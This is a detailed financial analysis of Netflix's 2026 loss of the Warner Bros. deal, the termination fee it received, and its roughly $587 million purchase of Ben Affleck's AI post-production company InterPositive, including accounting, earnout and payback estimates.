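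Part of that cost was the financing. Banks charge for promising to lend money even if the borrower never uses it, and companies usually spread these charges over the life of the loan. Netflix's financing arrangements for the Warner purchase ended on 27 February before it had borrowed anything, so it had to write off about $85 million of arrangement costs. This write-off accounts for more than the whole increase in its interest expense.

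Legal and advisory costs are harder to isolate. Netflix's general and administrative spending on outside firms rose $88 million from the same quarter of 2025, which the company attributed to legal fees and transaction costs, including those for Warner. It did not say how much Warner accounted for. Even if the whole increase was due to Warner, the two items would total $173 million, about 6% of the fee. This total excludes anything Netflix spent in 2025, when it negotiated and signed the original agreement.

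A much larger share of the fee went to tax. Netflix's income tax charge for the quarter rose by $941 million. At the US federal rate of 21%, tax on the fee alone would be about $588 million, before any state taxes or deductions. The rest of the increase had other causes, such as higher operating profit and a smaller tax benefit from employees' stock awards.

### Discipline or defeat

When Netflix withdrew in February, it said the deal no longer made financial sense at the price needed to match Paramount. In its April letter to shareholders (*Form 8-K*, 2026), Netflix called Warner "a nice accelerant" for its plans, "but only at the right price", and said it could also reach its goals by producing, licensing and working with partners.

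The figures partly support this explanation. If the networks were worth nothing, Netflix would have had to raise its bid by $3.25 a share, or about $8.5 billion in total, to match Paramount's offer. If they were worth $1 a share, as Paramount had argued, the increase would have been about $5.9 billion. Netflix's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus what it spends on property and equipment, was about $9.5 billion in 2025. A higher bid would also have meant giving up the $2.8 billion fee, and Paramount could have raised its own offer again.

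Netflix had also kept its offer at $27.75 throughout, and the January amendment changed only how it would pay. Netflix seems to have had a firm limit, though it may also have expected to win without paying more, since Warner's board had supported it for weeks. Investors were pleased at first, and Netflix's shares rose more than 10% on the day Warner ended the agreement.

The first argument for calling it a defeat is that Netflix had been willing to do so much to win. It had agreed to spend $72 billion, take on several times its existing debt, stop its share buybacks and risk a $5.8 billion payment if regulators objected. Companies rarely go that far for something they could easily do without. A competitor instead gained HBO, a century-old film studio and permanent ownership of some of the best-known titles in entertainment.

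Netflix can still license Warner's titles or order new series from Warner's television studio, as it did before the contest. But it will be negotiating with a company that also owns two streaming services and can keep its best material for itself.

Netflix's account is convincing about price but less so about how much it had wanted Warner, because the word "nice" seems too mild for such a large commitment. Nobody can know whether refusing to pay more was the right decision, because that depends on what Warner would have earned under Netflix's ownership.

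### Where the money went

The fee raised Netflix's free cash flow in the first quarter of 2026 and, through higher taxes, reduced it in the second. First-quarter free cash flow rose to $5.1 billion, from $2.7 billion a year earlier. The increase was smaller than the fee, partly because Netflix also spent about $0.8 billion more cash on content. Second-quarter free cash flow fell to $1.5 billion, from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Netflix (2026) told shareholders in July that higher tax payments, due in part to the fee, contributed to the decline.

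In April, Netflix raised its 2026 free cash flow forecast from about $11 billion to about $12.5 billion, mainly because of the fee after tax. It kept that forecast in July. The $1.5 billion increase is smaller than the roughly $2.0 billion that the fee seems to have added to first-quarter profit. Rounding in both forecasts may explain some of the gap, and other changes in expected spending or tax may explain the rest. Netflix's measure of free cash flow does not deduct acquisitions, so the price of InterPositive did not affect it.

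Netflix resumed buying back its shares after the Warner agreement ended. It spent $1.3 billion on buybacks in the first quarter, compared with $3.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025. In April the board authorised another $25 billion, on top of the $6.8 billion left from earlier authorisations. Netflix then bought $4.7 billion of stock in the second quarter, its most in any quarter, and in July it could still buy another $27.1 billion.

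In the first half of the year, Netflix generated about $6.6 billion of free cash flow and spent about $6.0 billion buying back shares and $0.6 billion on acquisitions. It finished June with $9.1 billion in cash, almost the same as at the start of January. It did not use the windfall to reduce its debt, which stayed at $14.4 billion, and it planned to replace $1 billion of bonds due later in the year with new borrowing.

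Fund manager Eric Clark welcomed the buybacks, telling Fortune that Netflix had taken advantage of a weak share price and that this sent "a positive signal" (Estrada, 2026, *Netflix stock hits a 52-week low after earnings*). Netflix paid an average of about $94 for the shares it bought in the first quarter, but by 20 October they were trading below $69. Netflix could have bought more shares for the same money by waiting, though shareholders who keep their stock for years may still benefit.

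### Growth without Warner

Netflix continued to add programming through partnerships, without having to buy the companies that made it. In June it began showing the channels and on-demand programmes of the French broadcaster TF1 to its members in France at no extra charge. It also expanded its agreement with the US National Football League and signed deals for podcasts and lifestyle videos.

Reports also linked Netflix, on thin evidence, with a possible purchase of Roku, whose devices and software bring streaming services to television sets. On 12 June Bloomberg reported that Roku had discussed a combination with at least one US media company, and Roku's shares rose 20%, according to Manfredi (2026), in *Roku Stock Surges 20% on Sale Talks*. That could have been Netflix or any of several other companies. Netflix announced no such deal in its July letter, where it repeated that it would consider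 "selective M&A", meaning occasional acquisitions.

Investors were by then more worried about how fast Netflix could grow. Revenue growth slowed from 16.2% in the first quarter to 13.4% in the second. Members watched only 2% more hours in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, though that was slightly more than the 1.5% increase in 2025. In July Netflix decided to publish its full viewing report once a year instead of twice. In *Netflix Earnings*, Morningstar thought this decision was the main reason the shares fell after the results, because it encouraged the view that the business was getting worse. Morningstar valued the shares at $80 and believed the market had overreacted.

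Netflix's shares closed at $74.35 on 16 July, just before those results, down about a third since April and 44% below their record high of June 2025.

The third quarter was more profitable than Netflix had expected. Xinhua's *Netflix Q3 net profit rises nearly 44 pct* (2026) reported that operating income rose 37% to $4.46 billion and net income rose 44% to $3.66 billion. These increases look larger because the charge for the Brazilian tax dispute lowered profit in the same quarter of 2025. The operating margin rose from 28.2% to 34.6%, but without the charge it would have been about 33.6% in 2025, and the increase would have been about one percentage point instead of about six.

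Revenue growth slowed again, to 11.8%, with revenue reaching $12.87 billion. Netflix also cut its forecast for 2026 advertising revenue from about $3 billion to $2.7 billion because it had introduced some advertising products more slowly than planned. It expected fourth-quarter revenue to grow 11.5%, compared with 17.6% a year earlier (Manfredi, 2026, *Netflix Warns of Disappointing Q4 Revenue As Growth Questions Remain*). It forecast full-year revenue of $51.1 billion, towards the lower end of its July range, and kept its 31.5% operating margin target.

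The results came a week after Netflix announced that it would cut nearly 1,000 jobs, about 6% of its workforce. *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) described the cuts as the company's largest in years. Netflix also replaced its head of content, Bela Bajaria, with Peter Rice, who would oversee series, films and live programmes worldwide, and dismissed its film chief, Dan Lin.

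The shares fell another 4.1% to $65.90 in trading after the results on 20 October, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (2026). Before that drop, they were down about 25% for the year. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, blamed weak viewing trends, slower revenue growth, a less promising outlook for margins and the change of content leadership, but did not mention Warner.

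Netflix's shares rose when it withdrew from the Warner deal, and their large fall began about two months later, in April, so the dates do not support blaming the fall on the loss of the deal. Much of the decline from the 2025 peak had also happened before the end of that year, when Netflix still expected to own Warner, and some investors may have sold because they disliked the purchase. The slower growth of 2026 makes the case for buying Warner look stronger in hindsight, since Warner would have brought more revenue and a large library, but it would also have brought tens of billions of dollars of debt while Netflix's own growth was weakening.

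### Paramount and Warner become Skydance

Paramount took a little over seven months to complete its purchase. Twelve state attorneys general fought the merger in court, according to Manfredi's *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes* (2026). The companies obtained all the regulatory approvals their agreement required, and the deal closed on 6 October 2026.

The purchase cost $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt. Fischer (2026), in *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance*, wrote that the deal made Ellison one of the most powerful people in culture and business. Ellison runs the combined company, renamed Skydance, with co-chief executive Ynon Kreiz, and technology is prominent in their plans.

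Skydance owns two major Hollywood film studios, Paramount and Warner Bros., and the streaming services Paramount+ and HBO Max. It also owns CBS, as well as CNN and the other Warner networks that Netflix had not wanted to buy. Under Netflix's agreement, Warner's shareholders would have kept a stake in those networks. Under Paramount's, they sold their entire stake in Warner and have an interest in the business only if they buy Skydance shares.

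Warner Bros. shareholders received $31.01666668 a share, according to the company announcement reproduced in *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery Merger Closes* (Parlevliet, 2026). The fraction of a cent came from the ticking fee, which under the final agreement accrued daily after 30 September at 25 cents a share per quarter. The merger closed six days after that date, and the delay cost Paramount about $44 million.

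## The terms of the InterPositive deal

Netflix announced its purchase of InterPositive on 5 March 2026 without giving a price. It completed the deal before the end of the month, possibly on the day of the announcement. The publicly known terms come from anonymous sources and a few lines in Netflix's accounts.

### The team and the senior adviser

Netflix announced the deal with statements from Affleck and two of its executives, Elizabeth Stone and Bela Bajaria, who was then head of content. All three talked about protecting artists' choices, but none mentioned savings or how long the team had agreed to stay.

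InterPositive's team of about 16 moved to Netflix, and Affleck, the company's chief executive, became a senior adviser. Netflix did not describe his duties, hours or pay, or say who would run the team. People with that title usually work part-time and manage nobody, which would leave him free to act and direct. The only hint about the job in his statement is that he looked forward to giving "the broader creative community" access to the tools. A well-known director can probably persuade other directors to try them more easily than an engineer can. Affleck's patent application had discussed recruiting "ambassadors" for much the same purpose.

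Affleck also had a production company, Artists Equity, with films to sell. The bargain could have included a first-look deal, giving Netflix the first chance to take the company's new projects, but neither the announcement nor Netflix's accounts connect such a deal to the purchase. If the sides negotiated the two together, the price of InterPositive should not include the value of the first-look deal, because US accounting rules require a buyer to record other business with the sellers separately. Netflix would count money for Artists Equity's films as content spending. Affleck could still have accepted less for one deal in return for more for the other, and outsiders could not tell.

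### Up to $600 million

Bloomberg Law's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI* (2026) reported the first figure six days after the announcement. People familiar with the deal, who asked for anonymity because the terms were private, said that Netflix would pay as much as $600 million. They said that it had paid less than that in cash, and that InterPositive's owners would earn "even more" if the company met certain performance targets. Netflix declined to comment, according to TheWrap's *Netflix to Pay Up to $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI Company*.

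The wording is ambiguous. "As much as $600 million" suggests a ceiling that includes any payment for meeting targets. But "even more" could mean more than the cash Netflix had already paid, in which case the sellers were waiting for the rest of a fixed sum, or more than $600 million, in which case there was no published limit to what they might get.

Buyers and sellers often agree on an earnout when they disagree about what a company is worth. The buyer pays the seller's higher price only if the company meets agreed targets. InterPositive was a natural candidate because it had patents and a few months of trials but no finished product. Nobody has reported what its targets were. They may have been the completion of certain tools or the number of productions using them, since sales would be a poor measure for a team that now works inside Netflix.

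### One sentence in the accounts

Netflix had published the price by the end of April. In a note to the accounts in its first-quarter 10-Q, it reported completing an acquisition in March for a total purchase price of about $587 million, "consisting of cash consideration". The sentence does not name the acquired company and appears directly above several lines about Warner and the termination fee.

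The acquisition in the note is almost certainly InterPositive, because the note mentions only one completed acquisition, and it was in the right month. Netflix's cash-flow statement shows $585.7 million spent on all acquisitions in the quarter, which leaves no room for another sizable purchase. Netflix could omit fuller details because US rules require them only for material acquisitions, meaning those large enough to influence an investor. InterPositive cost about 1% of Netflix's $61.0 billion in total assets.

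The small gap between $587 million and $585.7 million probably reflects routine accounting. A cash-flow statement reports the price of an acquisition minus the acquired company's cash, and InterPositive may have had about a million dollars when Netflix bought it. Rounding could also account for part of the gap.

Newspapers and trade sites picked up the figure only in July, when Netflix repeated the sentence in its second-quarter 10-Q. *Netflix Paid $587 Million in Cash for Ben Affleck's AI Startup InterPositive* (Manfredi, 2026) reported it on Friday 17 July, the day of the filing. *Ben Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (The Express Tribune, 2026) said the disclosure had ended "months of speculation", although the number had been public for most of those months. *Ben Affleck's big payday* (Gray, 2026) noted that the figure had already appeared in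 the first-quarter filing, and that the new filing did not name InterPositive either. The day before the second-quarter filing, Netflix had told shareholders how widely its productions were using generative AI, which may be why reporters were looking.

Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports no cash spent on acquisitions between April and June. Netflix therefore made no further payment in that quarter that it counted as part of the price of InterPositive, and it bought no other company for cash.

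### Goodwill and technology

A buyer has to divide the price of a company among the assets it can identify, such as patents, software and, in this case, the footage from the soundstage. The remainder is goodwill. The buyer has up to a year to finalize the figures.

How the purchase price is divided among finished software, goodwill and unfinished technology affects later profits. A company writes off finished software over the years it expects to use it, which lowers its profit in each of those years. Goodwill stays on the books at full value unless the company concludes that the business is worth less than it thought. Technology still in development also stays on the books until the company finishes or abandons it.

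Netflix did not publish a breakdown of the price in April, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of how much was for finished software. If Netflix had valued that software at $300 million and written it off over five years, the charge would have been $15 million a quarter. If the purchase closed on 5 March, about $4.5 million of that would have fallen in the first quarter and the full $15 million in the second, an increase of more than $10 million. Netflix's total charge for property, equipment and intangible assets, which also covers items such as office furniture and corporate jets, rose by only about $2 million, from $98.6 million to $100.5 million. On the same assumptions, finished software can hardly account for more than $60 million of the price, unless other charges happened to fall at the same time.

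The rest, about nine-tenths of the price, must be goodwill or unfinished technology. Netflix includes both in "other non-current assets" on its balance sheet, which rose by $627 million in the first quarter. Excluding leases and currency contracts, which Netflix reports separately, the increase was about $578 million, close to the price of InterPositive. Other items in the line may also have changed, so the match could be partly coincidence.

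If a large share of the price was for unfinished work, that would fit Stone's admission in March that InterPositive had no complete tool ready for every production. A large share for goodwill would mean that Netflix paid mostly for things accountants cannot list separately. These include the team's skills, because accountants do not treat employees as an asset, so whatever Netflix paid to get 16 experienced people at once is in the goodwill.

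### Pay for staying

Bloomberg Law's sources described an earnout, but Netflix recorded an all-cash price. Both can be true because of how US companies account for payments to people who sell a business and then go to work for the buyer.

Suppose a founder sells her company for $100 million, plus $20 million if its product is ready within two years. If she would be paid the $20 million even after leaving the company, it counts as part of the purchase price. The buyer estimates the value of that promise on the day of the purchase. If the buyer thinks she has an even chance of meeting the deadline, that value is about $10 million, and the buyer records a purchase price of $110 million. If the product is ready on time, the other $10 million reduces the buyer's profit in a later year, and the recorded purchase price doesn't change.

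If she loses the $20 million by leaving her job, the buyer must treat it as wages for future work under the rules of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards. The buyer records a purchase price of $100 million and charges the other $20 million against profit as she earns it. She may still think of the full $120 million as the price of her company, and her friends may give a reporter that figure.

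Netflix's figures imply that any earnout of the first kind is very small. A price of "approximately $587 million" lies between $586.5 million and $587.5 million, and Netflix had paid $585.7 million by the end of March. It can therefore have recorded at most about $1.8 million for promises to the sellers, and the cash InterPositive itself held may account for even that difference.

The earnout may have been small. If $600 million was the most Netflix could pay in total, it had about $13 million left to pay, or 2% of the price. This amount could be missing from the purchase price because only people who stay can collect it, or because Netflix thought the targets were so hard to reach that the earnout was worth almost nothing. Divided equally among 16 people, $13 million is about $800,000 each, which gives an engineer a good reason to stay but matters much less to an owner who has just received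 tens of millions.

Netflix may also have promised the team much more than $13 million, all of it as pay. It had an obvious motive, because InterPositive was based in Los Angeles and California law prevents most employers from forbidding their staff to join a competitor, although a buyer can get such a promise from someone who sells a stake in a business. Companies usually respond by offering money that employees lose if they leave. Such pay would be easy to miss in Netflix's accounts. A package of $100 million over four years would add about $6 million a quarter to technology and development costs, which passed $1 billion in the second quarter, up $48 million from the first.

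Finally, the sources may have been wrong. They might have seen a draft with an earnout and not heard that Netflix replaced it with cash late in the negotiation. But they evidently knew a good deal about the final agreement, because they were right that the cash came to less than $600 million, and that ceiling was within about 2% of the price Netflix later recorded.

TheWrap's report that InterPositive's "investors", including Affleck, would earn more if it met the targets makes an ordinary earnout less likely. RedBird, the investment firm that had backed the company, is not a Netflix employee, so any payment promised to it would be part of the purchase price, which has almost no room for one. Either Netflix valued that promise at close to nothing or the extra money was only for people who went to work at Netflix.

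If Netflix also agreed to pay a modest sum to people who stay, and the total was within the $600 million ceiling, the March report and the accounts could both be correct. A larger sum would also be consistent with the accounts, but then $600 million was not a ceiling. In either case, Netflix agreed to pay at least $587 million, and the full cost may be higher.

### Affleck's share

Gray's headline called the sale Affleck's "big payday", and The Express Tribune's headline also used the word "payday". Affleck's share of the money is not publicly known because the owners have not disclosed their stakes.

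Each 10% of the company would have brought its owner about $59 million before tax if the owners divided the money in proportion to their stakes. They may not have, because private investors often have the right to get their original investment back before anyone else is paid. Some of the 16 staff may also have had shares or options. Affleck could have made $100 million or $400 million, and either amount would be consistent with the published figures.

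### The size of the price

The $587 million price works out to $36.7 million per person for a team of 16, or about $49 million for a team of a dozen, the lower count that Bloomberg Law gave. The purchase looks much smaller next to Netflix's other spending.

| Compared with | Amount | InterPositive's price as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix's offer for Warner | $72 billion | 0.8% |
| Content budget for 2026 | About $20 billion | 2.9% |
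| Share buybacks, second quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 12% |
| Technology and development, 2025 | $3.4 billion | 17% |
| Termination fee | $2.8 billion | 21% |

The $20 billion figure for content is consistent with what Netflix told shareholders in July. The company expected its content amortization to grow by about 10% in 2026, from $16.4 billion, and its cash spending on content to be about 1.1 times the 2026 amortization, or $19.8 billion. It spent $9.9 billion in the first six months, which is on pace for the same total.

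Netflix had about 4.2 billion shares at the end of March, so the purchase cost its shareholders about 14 cents a share. Losing that much would not do the company much harm, but that does not make the purchase a good use of the money.

### What the tools would have to save

A better test is how much the tools must save Netflix to repay the price. If they remain useful for five years, they must save $117 million a year just to recover the $587 million. Shareholders could also have earned a return by investing that money elsewhere. If that return is 10% a year, a common assumption for a company like Netflix, the tools must save $155 million a year.

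The answer depends heavily on how long the tools last.

| Years of use | Savings needed each year | Share of a $20 billion content budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $236 million | 1.2% |
| 5 | $155 million | 0.8% |
| 10 | $96 million | 0.5% |

Ten years seems optimistic for any AI tool bought in 2026. Three years may be realistic for the models themselves, though the team could keep replacing them with better ones. The savings would also have to cover salaries, computing, any retention pay and tax. If Netflix paid 21% tax on the profit from its savings, it would need to save about $196 million a year before tax for five years, or less if it could deduct some of the purchase price.

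The tools can help only with Netflix's own productions, which made up 46% of what it wrote off for content in the first quarter of 2026. At that share, they would account for about $9.2 billion of a $20 billion content budget. The savings target of $155 million is less than 1% of the whole budget, but 1.7% of the part spent on Netflix's own productions. If post-production and visual effects make up a fifth of that part, the savings have to come out of about $1.8 billion, and Netflix needs to save about 8.5% of that each year. The one-fifth share is a guess that will be too high for a talk show and too low for science fiction.

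Affleck's patent application had forecast far larger savings, including a cut of about half in the cost of visual effects. If Netflix achieved even a quarter of those savings and used the tools on most of its productions, the purchase would comfortably pay for itself, though the forecast was a guess about a hypothetical film.

By July, roughly 300 Netflix titles had used generative AI that year. Spread over those titles, $155 million is a little over $500,000 each. An expensive drama might save that much on a few sequences, but a documentary or low-budget comedy might spend less than that on all its post-production. The count also covers any kind of generative AI, so not all 300 titles used InterPositive's tools.

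The benefit may also never appear as a saving. The collapsing building in *El Eternauta* gave viewers a shot that the producers would otherwise have left out. If InterPositive mostly helps directors to get more on screen, Netflix will have to earn its money back from viewers. Its revenue in 2025 came to about $139 for each paid membership, so it takes 1.1 million members, about a third of 1% of the total, to bring in $155 million a year. Some members might stay because the programmes look better, but Netflix could hardly attribute their decision to a specific improvement such as a repaired close-up.

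The purchase could also drive some viewers away. TechRadar's *Netflix shows its love for AI once again* called it "another reason to cancel my subscription" and quoted a Reddit user who thought such deals were "literally just a mass layoff". Such comments are weak evidence of what subscribers will do, and people have threatened to leave Netflix over many things. Still, losing 1.1 million members would cost Netflix as much as the tools have to bring in.

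### Whether Netflix overpaid

In March 2026 InterPositive had no known income, one known production using its tools, and a product that Netflix said was unfinished. It had built its system on open models, which anyone can download. A patent examiner had rejected one of its applications. Netflix already had its own group, Eyeline, doing similar work, and at least one person had left Eyeline for InterPositive the previous summer.

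Copying what InterPositive had would probably have cost Netflix much less than $587 million. Even at $1 million a week, eight months of filming on a soundstage comes to about $35 million. If a first-rate AI engineer costs $1 million a year, Netflix could have employed 117 of them for five years for the price of InterPositive. Netflix had built its own delivery network and advertising system, so it could presumably have hired a few dozen engineers and begun the work.

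A new team would have needed time, however, and Affleck's group had been at work since 2022. If Netflix needed two years to catch up, and the tools could save $155 million a year, the delay would cost it $310 million in lost savings, more than half of what it paid. This argument holds only if the tools save that much, and a buyer who doubts that they would should not pay for the head start.

Price per employee is a poor measure as well, because Netflix also got the patents, footage and trained models, and kept competitors from getting them. Paramount, which was about to acquire Warner, had a chief executive with a strong interest in technology, and the two large studios would have had many uses for a post-production tool. But no one has reported a rival bid for InterPositive, and a patent hinders competitors only if they need the method it covers.

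Affleck's name may itself have been valuable to Netflix. The company saves nothing if directors refuse to use the software, and many people in Hollywood distrusted AI. Directors might be more willing to consider a tool from an Oscar-winning filmmaker, already tried by David Fincher, than one from Netflix's engineers. Bajaria made a similar point in the announcement when she placed Affleck in a tradition of artists who lead the way with new technology. But Netflix engaged him only as an adviser and has not disclosed any promise from him to stay.

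Whether the price was reasonable depends on how much better InterPositive's tools were than those Netflix could have used without the purchase. Netflix had access to Eyeline's tools and to other companies', which were improving quickly. If those would have cut post-production costs by 8% and InterPositive's cut them by 10%, the purchase saved only the additional two percentage points, or about $37 million a year on the estimate above. Netflix would then need about 16 years to recover the price, ignoring the cost of capital, and at a 10% cost of capital it never would. If InterPositive could do things that no other tool could match for several years, $587 million was a reasonable price and perhaps a low one.

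Netflix has not published a forecast of savings or a comparison with other tools. Based on what outsiders can check, the price was high for the technology that existed in March. Netflix was betting mainly on a small team and what it would build next.

### The fee and the purchase

Netflix received a $2.8 billion fee from Paramount on 27 February and announced the purchase of InterPositive on 5 March. The fee was almost five times the purchase price, or more than three times after tax, so readers might conclude from the timing that Paramount's money paid for Affleck's company.

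Netflix could have paid for InterPositive without the fee. It had $9.0 billion in cash at the end of 2025, fifteen times the price, and could borrow up to $3 billion more at any time under an unused credit agreement with its banks. At the end of March, after paying for InterPositive, Netflix had $12.3 billion in cash. Without the fee, it would still have had about $9.5 billion, more than at the start of the year.

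The purchase does not seem to have been a reaction to losing Warner. InterPositive had been showing its work to outsiders since late 2025, and Netflix was interested from the start. Neither company has said when the talks began, but they must have been well advanced by the end of February, because the six days after Netflix lost Warner were very little time to agree a price, check who owned the patents and the footage, and negotiate new jobs for a whole team.

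Competition law also helps to date the deal. The two sides of a purchase this large generally have to notify the US government and wait 30 days before completing it, though officials can shorten the wait and some purchases are exempt. On 11 March Bloomberg Law described the cash as already paid. If that was right and the usual wait applied, the companies had notified the government by about 9 February, when Netflix still expected to own Warner and Paramount had not yet raised its offer to $31. Even if the purchase closed on 31 March, the usual wait would have required notice by 1 March, two days after the fee arrived.

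If Netflix had bought Warner, it would have needed to borrow most of $72 billion. InterPositive would have added less than 1% to that bill, so Netflix could have bought both. The fee may still have had a small effect on the terms. With billions of unexpected dollars in the bank and no merger to finance, Netflix had less reason to haggle over the last $50 million or to spread the payments over several years. That might explain why it paid nearly everything at once, but a seller with other options could also have insisted on that.

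## AI in Netflix productions since the purchase

In April Netflix gave stronger evidence that it had not bought InterPositive because of the fee. Spencer Neumann, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the January forecast for 2026 had included $275 million of acquisition-related costs, some of it for InterPositive. "It wasn't announced yet, but it was in our guidance," he said, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026). Netflix was therefore planning for the purchase more than a month before Paramount paid the fee.

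Neumann added that these costs reduced the operating margin. A company's purchase price does not directly reduce that margin, so he probably meant costs such as salaries, advisers' fees, the write-off of purchased software and any retention pay. He did not say how the $275 million was split between InterPositive and Warner.

### More from the content budget

Netflix (2026) told shareholders in its April letter that content was its "single largest area of spend", that generative AI could make this content "even more impactful", and that it had bought InterPositive to speed this up.

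"Impactful" could mean making the same series for less money or a better series for the same money. On that day's call, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said he expected AI to make content "better and better" and did not mention savings.

Sarandos said InterPositive's technology differed from other AI video applications because it was made specifically for filmmaking. He said filmmakers who had spent time with the tools were interested, and that Netflix was "seeing real momentum build around adoption". He did not say how many productions were using them. Netflix had owned the company for six weeks at most, so the momentum may have been mostly demonstrations and trials.

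He also said filmmakers at Netflix were already using AI to make reference images for sets, sketch scenes in advance, plan shots and create visual effects. He said all of this improved safety on set, and that people did not talk about that enough. He didn't explain how, but watching a moving sketch of a stunt may help a crew notice dangers before anyone performs it, and adding fire as a visual effect avoids the risk of burns from a real one.

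### Roughly 300 titles

In July, Netflix told shareholders that roughly 300 of its titles had used generative AI in 2026, mostly in post-production. It said the tools were increasingly producing better results than traditional methods, faster and at lower cost. It also said that some productions would have had to leave out important shots without them.

The 2026 figure of 300 titles covers every stage from concept to delivery, so a comedy whose designer generated one picture of a kitchen could count as much as a series with a generated battle. It therefore does not mean Netflix went from one title to 300 in the year after *El Eternauta*, which was only its first with generated footage on screen. Netflix did not say how many of the 300 had generated images on screen. It also did not say how many titles were in production, so nobody outside the company can work out what share used AI.

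In the letter, Netflix named three examples: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States. It said they used AI for enhanced crowds, historical battles and establishing shots (wide views that show where a scene takes place), but did not say which title used it for what. The battles probably belong to *The American Experiment*, a history documentary. The crowds would suit *Brasil 70*, about Brazil's third football World Cup win, because filling a stadium with extras is expensive. It is unclear from the list how *Glory* used AI.

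Netflix's total spending did not fall, whatever AI saved on these productions. In July, Sarandos expected content expense to rise about 10% in 2026, compared with an average of 8% a year over the previous five years. Sean Diffley, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked whether savings from AI could reduce the $20 billion content budget, or whether Netflix would put the money into more content and better pay for talent. Sarandos said the money would probably go into more content, but did not mention pay.

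### Seventeen minutes of *The American Experiment*

On the July call, Netflix (2026) gave speed and cost figures for AI work on only one production, the five-part documentary *The American Experiment*. Sarandos said it contained 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", produced "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options".

Gerut (2026) quoted the claim in the Fortune article *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* but left out its last three words, which contain the comparison. Sarandos did not say what the previous options were. A documentary maker who wants to show one of Washington's battles has no original footage to use, but can move a camera slowly across a painting, commission an animation, pay for conventional effects or stage the battle with actors and horses. Filming the painting might take an afternoon and staging the battle several weeks. Footage that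 costs half as much as the staged battle could still cost many times more than filming the painting.

Sarandos also said that AI had let the filmmakers expand the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before". He was probably comparing an actual cost with an estimated one, as he had with *El Eternauta*. The new claim is easier to believe, though, because it is less dramatic and covers 17 minutes of footage instead of one sequence.

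He gave no dollar amount, and the saving depends on what the conventional version would have cost. At $60,000 a minute, the 17 minutes would have cost about $1 million and AI would have saved about $500,000, which is close to the average saving per title that Netflix would need to recover the price of InterPositive. At $6,000 a minute, the saving would be about $50,000.

It is also unclear which costs Sarandos included. If the production got the software from another part of Netflix without paying for its development, the production's budget would understate what the work cost the company. "AI-enhanced" is vague as well, since it could describe an entirely generated battle or a real landscape with some soldiers added.

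### Eyeline, INKubator and InterPositive

Diffley had asked what Netflix had learned so far from InterPositive. Sarandos answered that it was "early days", then discussed the 300 titles. He said Netflix had other generative AI tools, from its effects group Eyeline and "our animation lab", and that the teams were working together.

The lab is presumably INKubator, Netflix's in-house AI animation studio. InterPositive's tools are less obviously useful there, because an animated film has no dailies to learn from.

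Neither the letter nor Sarandos's answer connects InterPositive with any of the three named titles. InterPositive probably didn't produce most of the AI footage in *The American Experiment*. The series came out about four months after the purchase, and work on its effects may well have begun before the purchase. Battles and establishing shots also tend to show things that nobody filmed, while InterPositive designed its tools to repair and extend what a crew had shot. Eyeline seems the likelier source, since it had already done this kind of work on *El Eternauta*. Enhanced crowds would suit InterPositive's tools better, because an artist usually starts with a shot of a smaller crowd.

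David Fincher's film about Cliff Booth is still the only production reported to have used InterPositive's tools, and its filmmakers tried them before Netflix owned the company. The 300 titles therefore show that filmmakers at Netflix were willing to use generative AI, but they provide little evidence about whether InterPositive was worth its price.

Netflix seems to be keeping the tools for its own productions. In April it said the purchase would provide "our creators" with more of them, and Sarandos called the technology proprietary. Netflix did not mention sales to other studios in its April or July letter. When Affleck spoke in March of giving access to "the broader creative community", he may have meant the many outside companies that make programmes for Netflix. Selling to competitors would bring in money, but Netflix would lose whatever advantage the tools give it. Other studios might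 not want them anyway, because a project-specific model has to learn from unreleased footage, which they would hesitate to show Netflix.

### *Animals*

Affleck is the most likely second user. *Animals*, his sixth film as a director, reached Netflix on 9 October 2026. The thriller is about a Los Angeles mayoral candidate and his wife, whose son is kidnapped. Affleck had planned to direct Matt Damon in the lead but played the part himself.

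Ben Affleck discussed *Animals* on 30 September at Screentime, a Bloomberg conference in Los Angeles. He said he had used AI "for lots of things" but was "a little bit hesitant" to say which, comparing this to a magician telling the audience where he has hidden the second rabbit. The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) reported the remarks. He also said that Netflix had given him no notes on the film, according to Cheng's *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition* (2026), so the choice to use AI was probably his own.

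Affleck thought *Animals* was a good example of ethical AI use because "it's a very human movie". That describes the story and the acting, but whether the use was ethical depends on other things, such as what the software was trained on, whether the actors agreed and who would otherwise have done the work.

The A.V. Club assumed that Affleck had used InterPositive's technology. He very likely had, but he did not name a product in the remarks it quoted. He returned to the subject in an October interview with Chitwood (2026), *Ben Affleck on ‘Radically’ Reworking ‘Animals’*, where he discussed what he had used AI for.

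Even if every AI shot in *Animals* came from InterPositive, the film would be a poor test of how useful the tools are to other people. Affleck knew the tools better than almost any other director and had a reputation to protect. Regular use by directors with no connection to the company would be better evidence.

### The change of management in October

Bela Bajaria helped present InterPositive to the public in March, and Netflix replaced her as head of content in October. In *Netflix co-CEO Sarandos says ‘we could do better’ after weak forecast*, Richwine and Singh (2026) report that Sarandos said her successor, Peter Rice, "understands talent relations" and that he wanted Netflix to be where creative people loved to work. Rice will need good relations with sceptical directors if he wants them to try the tools.

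With its third-quarter results on 20 October, Netflix told shareholders that it would keep expanding its service by licensing more programmes from other companies, Richwine and Singh reported. AI production tools do not reduce the cost of those programmes, which limits how much the tools can save.

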